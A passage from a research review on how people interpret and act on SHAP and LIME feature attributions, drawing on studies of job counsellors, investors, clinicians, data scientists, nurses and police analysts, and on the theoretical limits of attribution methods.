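Most of the harm came when counsellors overruled the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that the list drew attention to the disputed feature and away from others that mattered, and the figures are consistent with this. In the centres without SHAP, counsellors' changes to the rating were correct about 27 percentage points more often in cases where the list would have included college education than in other cases, so they seem to have had some skill in spotting which graduates would find work. In the centres with SHAP, the difference was only about five points.

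The confidence figures are hard to explain as rationalisation. If counsellors had used the list to defend their belief about graduates, those who overruled the model should have become more confident. Instead they were slightly less confident, while those who accepted the rating were more confident. But counsellors chose whether to keep the rating, so the two groups may have handled different cases.

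The result also depends on a single feature, and the paper gives estimates only for high-risk predictions. The experiment ran into the first months of the pandemic, when graduates' chances of finding work may have been unusual. In a different year, either the counsellors or the model could have turned out to be right. Wan and colleagues point out that people's beliefs can include useful knowledge that a model lacks, in which case a conflict between those beliefs and the model could improve decisions.

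### Twenty possible experiments

The researchers assigned SHAP to whole centres, because technical limits ruled out assigning it to individual counsellors. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six:

$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20$$

If SHAP made no difference, each of these 20 choices was equally likely to produce the largest apparent effect, so the actual choice had a 1 in 20 chance of producing it. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.05, or 0.10 for a test that counts effects in either direction. The 2022 paper nevertheless reports significance at the 0.01 level, because its test reshuffled individual cases as if the researchers had assigned each one separately. The 2024 regressions likewise treat thousands of cases as separate evidence, with no adjustment described for the six centres.

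Having thousands of cases helps to measure what happened in each centre, but not to determine whether the centres would have differed anyway. One centre handled 62% of registrations in the comparison group, according to the papers' table. If its counsellors rated graduates or used the confidence scale in an unusual way, that habit could be mistaken for the effect of not seeing SHAP.

Wan and colleagues argued in 2022 that differences between centres were unlikely to explain their result, because the effect grew with the gap in shared features and the centres would have to differ in a way that produced the same pattern. Counsellors in the two groups were also similar in age, education and experience. This makes the result more believable, but a few centres where staff were especially cautious about unusual cases could also produce it. The pattern should be tested again with more centres, and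 until then the p-values are a poor guide to how certain it is.

### When agreement should make people surer

Even if the effect is real, it can be sensible for people to become more confident when a model agrees with them. Suppose a counsellor and a model each choose correctly between two answers in 70% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, both would be right in 49 and both wrong in nine. They would then be right in 49 of the 58 cases where they agree, or 84%, so the counsellor should be more confident in those cases than when she worked alone.

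That reasoning assumes that she and the model reached their ratings independently, which is less likely when they used the same features. If she rated someone as high-risk because he is over 56, and the model did so mainly for the same reason, both ratings rest on the same piece of evidence. The model's agreement should reassure her more if its rating was based on other facts. However, familiar features may give some assurance that the model has not relied on something absurd, like the patient ID in Ribeiro and colleagues' medical example, and unfamiliar ones may be a good reason to doubt the prediction.

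To tell justified confidence from bias, researchers would need to compare accuracy as well as confidence between cases with many shared features and cases with few. Counsellors' confidence was justified if their accuracy rose with it by a similar margin, but agreement misled them if accuracy was the same in both groups. The 2022 paper reports only confidence, but the researchers collected the outcomes for their 2024 paper, so they could make this comparison. A new experiment should also record what counsellors believe before they see the model, and randomly vary which of the model's important features they see for the same case, so that the effect of a case being typical isn't mistaken for the effect of agreement.

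### Borrowers and apartments

The two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) come closer to this design. Both had a group that saw only predictions and measured how people weighed information before and after they saw explanations.

In the first, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest ten units of money with strangers who could repay double or keep everything. The investors saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction, then the first ten again without help. One group saw LIME bars next to the predictions, and the other did not.

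The bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against repayment and that agreeableness hardly mattered. Investors already distrusted competitive borrowers, but they had at first relied most on agreeableness. While they could see the bars, they cut the weight they gave agreeableness by 45% and more than tripled the weight they gave competitiveness. After the bars disappeared, competitiveness kept a good part of its extra weight, but agreeableness regained its old importance. The investors had held on only to the lesson that fit what they already believed.

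Investors who saw the bars made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only the predictions. Most of the difference came from highly competitive borrowers whom the AI expected to repay. Investors with bars refused 46.5% of them, and investors without bars refused 21.2%. Those with bars had focused on one bar that confirmed a suspicion and overruled a prediction that already took that trait into account. The gap remained when both groups decided alone again, at 56.5% for those who had seen the bars and 62.7% for those who hadn't.

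The second experiment used 153 people from the German property business and measured their beliefs directly. Before and after they priced eight apartments, they stated how many euros per square metre they thought three things added or took away: the city, a balcony, and the local share of Green voters. Some had no help, some saw an AI's price, and some saw the price with SHAP values. Bauer and colleagues described the change in belief with a weighted average:

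$$\text{later belief} = a \times \text{earlier belief} + (1-a) \times \text{explanation}$$

If an expert thinks that a balcony adds €1,000, SHAP gives it €600, and the weight on her own belief, *a*, is 0.75, she will end up at €900. People who saw only the AI's price changed their beliefs by €165 on average, no more than those without help, while people who saw SHAP values changed theirs by €299. The weight an expert gave to a SHAP value depended on whether it matched her belief about whether the feature raised or lowered the price.

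| Expert's confidence in the earlier belief | Pull when SHAP contradicted it | Pull when SHAP agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Experts did learn from explanations that contradicted their beliefs, but less than from explanations that agreed with them. The difference was clear only for beliefs they held with confidence. Agreement affected confident and unconfident beliefs about equally, but contradiction changed confident beliefs less.

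Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because someone who updated beliefs by the rules of probability would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched what she already believed. That is true if she already knows how reliable the explanation is. If she doesn't, a surprising claim is a reason to doubt the source. A property expert who sees an explanation in which a balcony reduces the price of a good apartment should wonder whether the model is wrong. So the experts' caution may have been partly reasonable. The lay investors' selective learning is harder to defend, because it made their decisions worse.

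The experts also overgeneralized from the explanations. In the last task, they priced an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different housing market, without any help. Experts who had earlier seen SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne priced it at an average of €3,140 if the district had few Green voters and €6,092 if it had many. For experts who had seen only the AI's prices, the averages were €5,141 and €4,600. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The experts who saw SHAP values had clearly learned something from them, because people who only wanted support for decisions they had already made would have had no use for the explanations in a new city.

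### Doctors' opinions of explanations

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), which Nicolson and colleagues cite, found no correlation between how highly intensive-care doctors rated explanations and how much the explanations influenced them. This could be because people mainly want explanations to support what they already think, in which case they may value explanations that don't change their decisions.

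A doctor may praise an explanation that left her prescription unchanged because it supported the dose she had already chosen, or because she checked her dose against it properly and found no reason to change. Another doctor may call an explanation useless after following it without noticing. The lack of correlation between how useful doctors find explanations and how much the explanations change their prescriptions is therefore only weak evidence of rationalisation.

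Doctors' first judgements are open to change. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in a physical simulation changed their first prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI's suggestion. This figure measures the response to the suggestion, so explanations may have had little to do with these changes.

A 2025 study by Nicolson and colleagues suggests that people sometimes know when an explanation has helped them. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with predictions and to 14.3 with explanations, though the second drop was not significant. Their confidence rose slightly at each step. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates had improved.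 This is weak evidence because only ten people took part, and the explanations compared parts of the image with earlier scans instead of giving attributions.

### Reading less when the AI agrees

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly what people do with explanations that agree with them. The researchers analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants recorded a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

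Participants spent about half as long on the second choice when the AI agreed with their first. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% did not follow it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that student. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it, but this result and the timings together suggest that people skim an explanation once they have the answer they expected. That would make them unlikely to notice when they and the AI are both wrong.

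Participants often gave up their first judgement when the AI disagreed, changing their minds 42.9% of the time. They did so in 48% of cases where the AI was right and 34% where it was wrong. When the AI agreed, they changed fewer than one choice in 100.

The longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up, even though slower choices were no more accurate. First choices were right 65.4% of the time when they took under two seconds and 64.6% when they took over 20. People seem to have grown attached to a choice by working on it, much as the participants in Tetlock and colleagues' accountability experiment defended positions they had already taken. Slow choices may also have involved students who were harder to judge, in which case sticking to the first answer could be reasonable.

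Explanations seemed to make people more willing to switch. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bar charts and 6.5 times as high with text. But the groups with no explanation and with highlighting took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had set the AI's suggestions by hand. The bar-chart and text groups saw a real model with SHAP values, so the difference may come from the AI or the round rather than the explanations. With text, people who had no experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

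An earlier experiment from the same laboratory shows that a plausible explanation can have little effect once people have chosen. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. After making all ten choices, they saw suggestions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw bogus explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

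Both groups switched in only about 8% of disagreements. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and nobody objected that some mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about. Participants with explanations reported somewhat more trust in the AI, but only 31 people answered those questions, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences in switching or in opinions of the AI. People can evidently find an explanation plausible without acting on it. However, these explanations were invented, and participants were right not to follow the AI because it did no better than chance.

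### Which of the two the evidence supports

The evidence is stronger that people read attributions selectively before deciding than that they use them to justify decisions already made. Bauer and colleagues measured what people relied on beforehand and compared them with a group that saw only predictions. Explanations changed both beliefs and decisions, and had more effect where they agreed with what people already thought. The job-counsellor results on graduates also suggest that explanations influence decisions, although six centres are too few to establish this. If attributions only supplied reasons for decisions already made, accuracy would not have changed in either study.

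None of these experiments demonstrates rationalisation in the strict sense, because none shows that people gave reasons that had not produced their decisions. The counsellors did not record a judgement before seeing the model. Spillner and colleagues collected first judgements, but they analysed switching and timing, not the reasons people gave. The new reasons people gave in Weerts and colleagues' experiments suggest rationalisation but don't establish it.

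That leaves plenty of room for rationalisation, especially when the model agrees with the person. In those cases, Spillner and colleagues' participants almost never changed their answer and spent the least time on the explanation. A loan officer in that position has made his decision and barely read the chart, but still has to record reasons in the file. The experiments did not cover that last step.

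## What users take attributions to mean and what they mean

Even a careful reader with no opinion to defend can misunderstand an attribution chart. People commonly assume that a bar shows how much the output would change without the feature, that the feature causes the outcome, that a short bar means the feature is unimportant, or that the baseline describes a normal case. Each assumption is sometimes true, so experience won't reliably correct it.

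### Taking a feature away

In the credit example, the applicant's risk is 0.70 and her low income has an attribution of 0.15. Averaging income out, by running the model with other applicants' incomes in place of hers, lowers the risk by 0.20 to 0.50, not to the 0.55 a user might naturally expect from subtracting the attribution. The attribution is smaller than the drop because it also averages in the 0.10 that income adds on its own. Subtracting the attribution would work if the model only added up separate effects, because each feature would then contribute the same amount whichever others were present.

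The phrase "without the default" is even more ambiguous. Suppose the officer discovers that the default on the applicant's record belongs to someone else. Subtracting its attribution of 0.35 leaves a risk of 0.35, and averaging the default out gives 0.30, but that average includes people who have defaulted. If one applicant in five has a default, the 0.30 combines one part at 0.70 with four parts at 0.20, so her risk with a clean record is 0.20. A bank that refuses everyone above 0.25 would refuse her on the first two figures and approve her on the third. To get the third, the officer needs to correct the record and run the model again.

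Even the sign of an attribution can mislead someone who wants to know what to change. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, *x*, that gives people a score of

$$f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$$

If a model scores people on a single input, *x*, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the average score is 0, then someone with *x* = 1 who scores 2 gets an attribution of +2 for *x*. She may try to raise *x* further, because it is above average and seems to have helped her. But she already has the highest score the model can give, and raising *x* to 2 would lower her score to 1.

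### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. For example, suppose a bank predicts risk from income alone and compares an applicant who earns $30,000 with two reference applicants who earn $60,000 and $80,000. Her predicted risk is 0.50 and theirs is 0.20, so her income gets an attribution of 0.30.

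Two versions of this model could produce the same chart even if earning $32,000 would lower her risk to 0.45 in one and raise it to 0.55 in the other. The calculation never runs the model at $32,000, so nobody could tell from the chart whether a small pay rise would help her.

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP. Completeness is the adding-up property of Shapley values. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For any such method and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, a model exists that responds in each way, and the method gives the feature the same attribution in both models. As in the income example, the proof fixes how the model behaves near the applicant, then adjusts the model elsewhere until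 the attribution reaches the desired value.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether risk rises or falls with income. Call her lowest chance of being right about any rising model her sensitivity, and her lowest chance of being right about any falling model her specificity. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a guess.

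The result requires a model class flexible enough to take the shapes used in the proof, as neural networks of reasonable size are. It also requires that some baseline cases lie outside the small range of values in question, and that the user has only the attribution to go on. An officer who knows that the bank designed its model so that risk never rises with income can rule out the second version in the example. Linear models are exempt because most attribution methods describe them correctly. The theorem as written does not cover tree-based models, which are common for tabular data, because they predict in steps, but the income example works just as well with steps.

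Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a guarantee about the worst case might matter little if bad cases were rare. For one family of very simple models, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. Using SHAP to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, was little better than guessing. LIME and other methods that depend only on the model's behavior near the case sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

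None of this makes SHAP wrong about each feature's share of the gap from the baseline. To find out how a change would affect the prediction, the researchers recommend running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. For example, a loan officer could type in a different income.

### Prediction and cause

A model can use any feature that correlates with the outcome, so a large attribution does not show that the feature causes the outcome. For example, a loan applicant may have defaulted in the past because her work is irregular, and that irregular work may also make her likely to miss payments on a new loan. Deleting the default from her record would lower her predicted risk without making her any less likely to miss payments.

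*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear example from work with social workers in Colorado who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A model with 461 inputs predicted how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. A SHAP list divided the inputs into "risk factors" and "protective factors", terms the social workers already used. For one child, a large bar showed the parents' missing birth dates as protective, and a participant could not imagine why.

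One possible reason is that agencies hold fuller records on families they have dealt with often. If so, missing dates would predict a lower chance of removal without protecting anyone, which the word "protective" makes hard to see. Filling in the dates could then raise the score without putting the child in any more danger.

The causal misreading that Zytek and colleagues report arose with a different display, which let people change a factor and see how the score changed. Screeners had asked what they could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk. They could not find this out from the model, because it had not learned causal relationships.

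Wording can encourage the same mistake. Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, built a tool that estimates whether a patient with motor neurone disease has a low quality of life. It uses the patient's age at onset, any difficulty breathing while lying flat, and the main carer's employment before taking on that role. Eight of the 28 clinic staff invited to take a survey about the tool responded, and some were unsure how to read its SHAP display. The researchers then replaced the display with bars and short descriptions. These describe some features as "associated with a lower risk" but others as "increasing the risk", which implies that those features cause it.

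### Short bars

Researchers sometimes take a value near zero to mean that a feature has no effect. In a study of clinical trials quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that the corresponding rules for admitting patients had made no difference to the survival results.

A value of zero can also come from effects that cancel out. Suppose the average risk at another bank is 0.30. An applicant's risk is 0.20 with only her low income in the calculation, 0.50 with only her default, and 0.60 with both. Low income lowers the risk by 0.10 if it comes first and raises it by 0.10 if it comes after the default, so its attribution, the average of the two, is zero. Yet averaging over incomes instead of using hers would lower her risk from 0.60 to 0.50. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.55, her low income changes the decision from approval to refusal,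 even though the explanation shows no bar for it.

Two theoretical papers show that Shapley values can misrepresent a feature's relevance even when they are computed exactly. Both count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values are enough to determine the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of inputs. The second paper leaves open how often this happens, so the proofs are a reason for caution with small values but don't show how many attribution charts are wrong.

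Correlated features are a more everyday cause of short bars. Imagine that the first bank's data contain the same default twice, once from a credit agency and once in the bank's own files. Kumar and colleagues work out what happens when a feature has an exact copy, using the version of SHAP that fills in missing features from similar cases. With the figures from the credit example, their formulas give

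$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.20) = 0.167$$

$$\phi_{\text{default}} = \phi_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.40) = 0.167$$

| | One default record | Two identical records |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.15 | 0.167 |
| Recent default, credit agency | 0.35 | 0.167 |
| Recent default, bank's files | – | 0.167 |

In half of the possible orders, the default comes after its copy and adds nothing, so its bar shrinks by more than half. The score is still 0.70, but the default now looks no more important than low income. The two default bars add up to 0.333, slightly less than the original 0.35.

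Other versions of SHAP treat the two records as independent. If the model uses only one of them, the other correctly gets an attribution of zero. But these versions have to run the model on impossible applicants, who have a default in one record and none in its exact copy, and the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by designing models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones the SHAP software creates, so that the explanations looked fair. A short bar for a protected attribute is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

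The Colorado screeners had a milder form of this problem. Their model used a child's age both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no age bands, so one band could have a large attribution while the numeric age had almost none. Zytek and colleagues reduced the confusion by merging these entries and adding up their attributions.

### The average case

The average prediction may not be close to the prediction for any actual applicant. The baseline of 0.20 in the credit example could come from a bank where four in five applicants have a risk of 0.05 and the rest have a risk of 0.80. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no possible case that would get the average output. An applicant at this bank with a risk of 0.15 would have a chart whose bars point, on balance, towards lower risk, although she is riskier than most of the other applicants.

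An attribution also depends on whom the average covers. The Colorado tool compared each child with children who had already been reported to child protection services. Two earlier reports could appear as a protective factor, because the average child in that group had more. Compared with all the children in the county, two earlier reports would probably look like a warning. A screener who assumes the comparison is with all children will find the bar more reassuring than it should be.

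### Data scientists and lay users

Technical training does not prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists working with interpretability tools, including the SHAP software, and surveyed 197. According to Kumar and colleagues, many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. This is worrying because checking models is one of the best-supported uses of attributions. The husky experiment shows that people can spot an absurd feature such as snow, but they can more easily miss a subtler fault if they misunderstand the numbers.

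Kumar and colleagues also describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson in a company where data scientists presented a new model to managers. The managers judged the model useful because some of the features ranked most important matched what they believed about the business. When other features did not match, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know. Surprising features therefore did not count against the model, even though expected ones had counted in its favour.

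People without technical training may not notice how little they have understood. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 40 people from a university mailing list and 107 online workers to study a model that predicted loan defaults. A researcher supervised the first group by video. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, with each cell coloured by its SHAP value, and could bring up more requests or invent their own.

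They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The online workers had also rated their understanding earlier, after studying the predictions without explanations.

| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
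| After exploring SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

SHAP values made the online workers more confident that they understood the model. Writing about it and answering the questions did little to change that confidence, which fell only when they saw their scores. Online workers got an average of 2.7 questions right and the supervised group got 2.9, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing. The supervised group had already become less confident while writing, perhaps because they spent longer on it.

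Every participant explored SHAP values before answering the questions, so the experiment can't show whether the values helped. People would also lose confidence in almost any subject after learning that most of their answers were wrong. But the results show that feeling you understand a model from its SHAP values is a poor guide to whether you can predict what it will do.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest what went wrong. All of them realised that features affected one another, but they often misjudged by how much. Some generalised from a few striking cases, concluding for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and overlooked another feature that also mattered. Some assumed that a feature would always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

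### Reading a chart and acting on it

A more recent study, *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these findings. The researchers showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the display of a test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each clinician assessed eight real cases and saw the display with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the display that included them.

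The clinicians also reported in all 240 assessments, including the five in which they misinterpreted the values, that SHAP had improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. Chromik and colleagues' online workers likewise felt that they understood more after seeing SHAP values. The sepsis study shows that clinicians can read such a display accurately, but it mainly measured interpretation and opinion, so it does not show whether the display would help them diagnose or treat patients better.

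The two studies also set different tasks. Chromik and colleagues asked people to predict what the model would do with new applicants, which requires knowing how the features interact. Watson and colleagues asked clinicians to interpret the values for a given case. Someone can interpret those values perfectly, by seeing which result raised a patient's score the most, and still be unable to predict what the model would do with a new case.

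Acting on a chart takes medical knowledge as well. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a tool, still in development, that uses scans to detect cachexia, a dangerous wasting, in lung cancer patients. The interviewers showed them a SHAP list for an imaginary patient, with features such as the size of particular muscles and organs. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the features and five said partly familiar, although some turned out to know little more than the names.

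Ten clinicians told the interviewers that they could not use the list to judge the tool's recommendation. The two who said they could were both specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with scans like these. The oncologists and other doctors who treat the patients could see which muscle had counted most but did not know whether it should have. Several clinicians had wanted an explanation partly so that they could pass it on to patients, but a doctor could repeat the list accurately and still have no reason to believe the recommendation.

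Thirteen interviews about one imaginary patient can't show how common this is, but people in the think-aloud study of income predictions had a similar difficulty. The Colorado screeners were better placed, because most of the factors they saw concerned families and earlier reports, which they knew how to assess. The 13 screeners in the final study found the SHAP list helpful in 92% of their case reviews. But they reviewed no cases without explanations for comparison, and the data were synthetic, so Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether the list led to better decisions.

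### When a misreading changes the decision

None of these studies compared the decisions of people who misread a chart with those of people who read it correctly. We can still work out where each mistake would matter.

Dismissing short bars is probably the most harmful misreading, because it affects what busy people check. At the second bank, an officer might not look at the income record because the bar for income is zero. If the record is wrong, he misses a mistake whose correction could have reversed the refusal. Splitting one fact across several correlated features has a similar effect, especially on a screen that shows only the four longest bars. Subtracting a bar from the score matters less often, because it changes a decision only if the officer wants to discount a feature and the true figure falls on the other side of the bank's limit, as it did for the applicant with someone else's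 default.

Mistaking a predictor for a cause does not harm a decision that needs only a prediction. The bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and a default can help predict that without causing anything. The mistake does undermine the officer's explanation if he writes that the default makes her likely to miss payments. It affects the decision itself when staff choose how to help someone. A job counsellor who sees that poor qualifications raise a person's predicted risk may send him on a course, but the course will help only if employers care about the qualification itself rather than something that usually goes with it.

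The effect of mistaking the baseline for a normal case depends on how people decide. An officer who compares the score with a fixed limit doesn't use the baseline, so the mistake will appear only in what he writes, for instance that the applicant is safer than most. The Colorado screeners weigh risk factors against protective ones in a short discussion, so listing two earlier reports as protective could change their decision.

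All of this assumes that people act on the chart, and the fraud analysts seem hardly to have done so. But misreading the chart can distort the reasons recorded in the file even if the chart played no part in the decision. Suppose the officer at the second bank refuses the applicant on her score alone, then leaves income out of the reasons because its bar is zero. The omission doesn't affect his decision, but the applicant won't know that her income record is worth checking.

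## How attributions are used to record decisions and explain them to others

After a loan officer refuses an application, he writes a note for the file, he may have to answer his manager's questions, and the bank has to send the applicant a letter. He can take the wording for all three from an attribution chart, even if the chart had no effect on his decision. People who see justification as part of the job consider this a proper use of the chart. Whether it works depends on the manager and the applicant, whom most experiments on attributions leave out.

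### Who receives explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed more than 30 people from 20 organisations. They found that the main users of explanations were engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models. Attributions were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common attributions. Some loan officers and content moderators also received them, but end users generally did not. The organisations had not clearly defined what they wanted explanations to achieve.

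There is little newer evidence on how widely explanations are used. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, still described developers as the main users, but cited Bhatt and colleagues as the source. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mentions a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals, of whom only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

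Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) describe who could use explanations in government in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, drawing on more than 100 projects with public agencies and non-profits. They illustrate five uses with a system that predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct or unjustified force.

| Use | Who receives the explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
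| Finding faults in the model | Its developers | The model is using the outcome of an inquiry that came after the incident |
| Deciding whether to adopt the model | Senior officers | A high number of past investigations raises the risk score |
| Deciding whether to act on a prediction | Internal affairs staff | The factors behind one officer's score look unreliable |
| Deciding how to act | Staff who choose the remedy | The officer has had many stressful call-outs and may need lighter duties |
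| Challenging or changing the result | The officer concerned | His record contains a mistake |

The same chart would not suit all these people. A developer needs the exact name of each input, while the officer needs a description he can check against his own memory. The five uses don't include writing up a decision or defending it to a superior, although an explanation given to the officer would partly serve that purpose. The list comes from the researchers' experience, so it doesn't show how common each use is.

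Managers seem to want reasons for individual cases. Haas and colleagues studied a carmaker's system for deciding how much to contribute to customers' repair costs as a goodwill gesture. They had expected managers and internal reviewers to prefer an overview of the model, but staff of all kinds preferred to look at particular requests. Among 23 staff, the most popular of four designs used SHAP values to produce a ranked list of factors, described in words. This list is easy to read and to copy into a file, but it leaves out how much each factor mattered. Staff agreed that the explanations increased their trust, but the survey did not test whether the added trust was justified.

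### Nurses who question a shift

The most detailed field evidence on explaining decisions to the people they affect comes from a hospital in Taiwan. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six months in 2023 when managers planned shifts by hand with the next six months, when the managers used AI software. The study covered 156 nurses in eight departments. All of them had an hour of training, which included how to read SHAP values, and 82 then looked at a SHAP explanation at least once in each scheduling cycle.

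Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were also more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456, so differences in viewing could account for about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may instead have been more willing to look. They also did not test whether nurses understood what they saw. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, 40 more than viewed them regularly, so some must have based their answer on an occasional look or a general impression of the system.

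When the researchers interviewed staff, all eight managers and 21 of the 24 nurses described the explanations as a way of settling disputes. One manager reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules and described showing the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned a shift. This manager was using attributions to justify decisions to the people affected.

However, the schedules themselves had become fairer. Nurses with less than three years' experience made up 26.9% of the staff. They had worked 42.1% of the night shifts under the old system and worked 27.4% under the new one. We would expect fewer complaints after that change even if nobody had explained anything. No nurses got the new schedules without explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the fairer schedules.

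The explanations also probably didn't answer the nurses' questions. The SHAP values explained a model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on. A separate program then assigned the shifts, taking account of fairness, nurses' preferences, legal limits and the skills each ward needed. A nurse might have to work on Saturday night because the ward needed one more person with her qualification, and a chart of her predicted workload wouldn't show that.

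The explanations also used only the nurse's own data, to protect privacy. But a nurse who complains about a shift often wants to know why she got it and a colleague didn't. A manager could therefore end the argument with a chart that doesn't answer her question. In the interviews, 11 of the 24 nurses still described tension, despite the explanations, over cases where fairness rules had overridden their preferences.

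### What doctors would tell patients

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 15 German health professionals, 12 of them cardiologists, about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. They all saw the same patient's predicted risk with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart of seven laboratory values, a table of changes to those values that would have lowered the risk, and a short rule based on two of the values. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first.

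They were less sure about showing it to others. Four people commented favourably on using the SHAP chart with patients and two unfavourably. Three commented favourably on using it with colleagues and two unfavourably. Most of the 15 did not comment on either use. One cardiologist thought the detailed table would not suit patients, who want to know whether things will get better or worse. Another suggested putting the short rule in a discharge letter or a note to a family doctor. Ten of the 15 had ranked that rule last, many because it added little to what they already knew. A non-specialist might find it useful for the same reason, since it contains the two values a specialist would look at first.

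Seven of the professionals were unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant, though a brief explanation usually helped. A patient would need at least as much help, and the doctor would have to provide it. Ten said the chart matched their own view of the case. In such cases, a doctor could easily present the chart to a patient as support for the doctor's opinion, whether or not it had influenced that opinion.

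The doctors were discussing hypothetical conversations with patients. The prototype was not in use, the interviewers showed only one patient's case, and no patients took part. The interviews suggest which explanations doctors would be willing to pass on, but not what patients would understand from them.

### Police analysts

In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, a police research unit predicts each week which residential areas are at higher risk of burglary. Analysts in regional departments check the predictions and forward them, and patrol officers eventually act on them. For *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues observed four analysts in three departments early in 2025, then gave them a tool that answered a fixed set of questions about the predictions. The tool used LIME to show which factors mattered most, and other methods to answer questions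 such as what would have changed the result.

Two analysts said they might use the tool to answer questions they receive or to get to know the model better. The other two thought it could help newcomers. All four suggested improvements, and the most common difficulty was the tool's language. The model's factors were statistics such as the number of offences within a certain distance and period, and the analysts found descriptions of them too "scientific".

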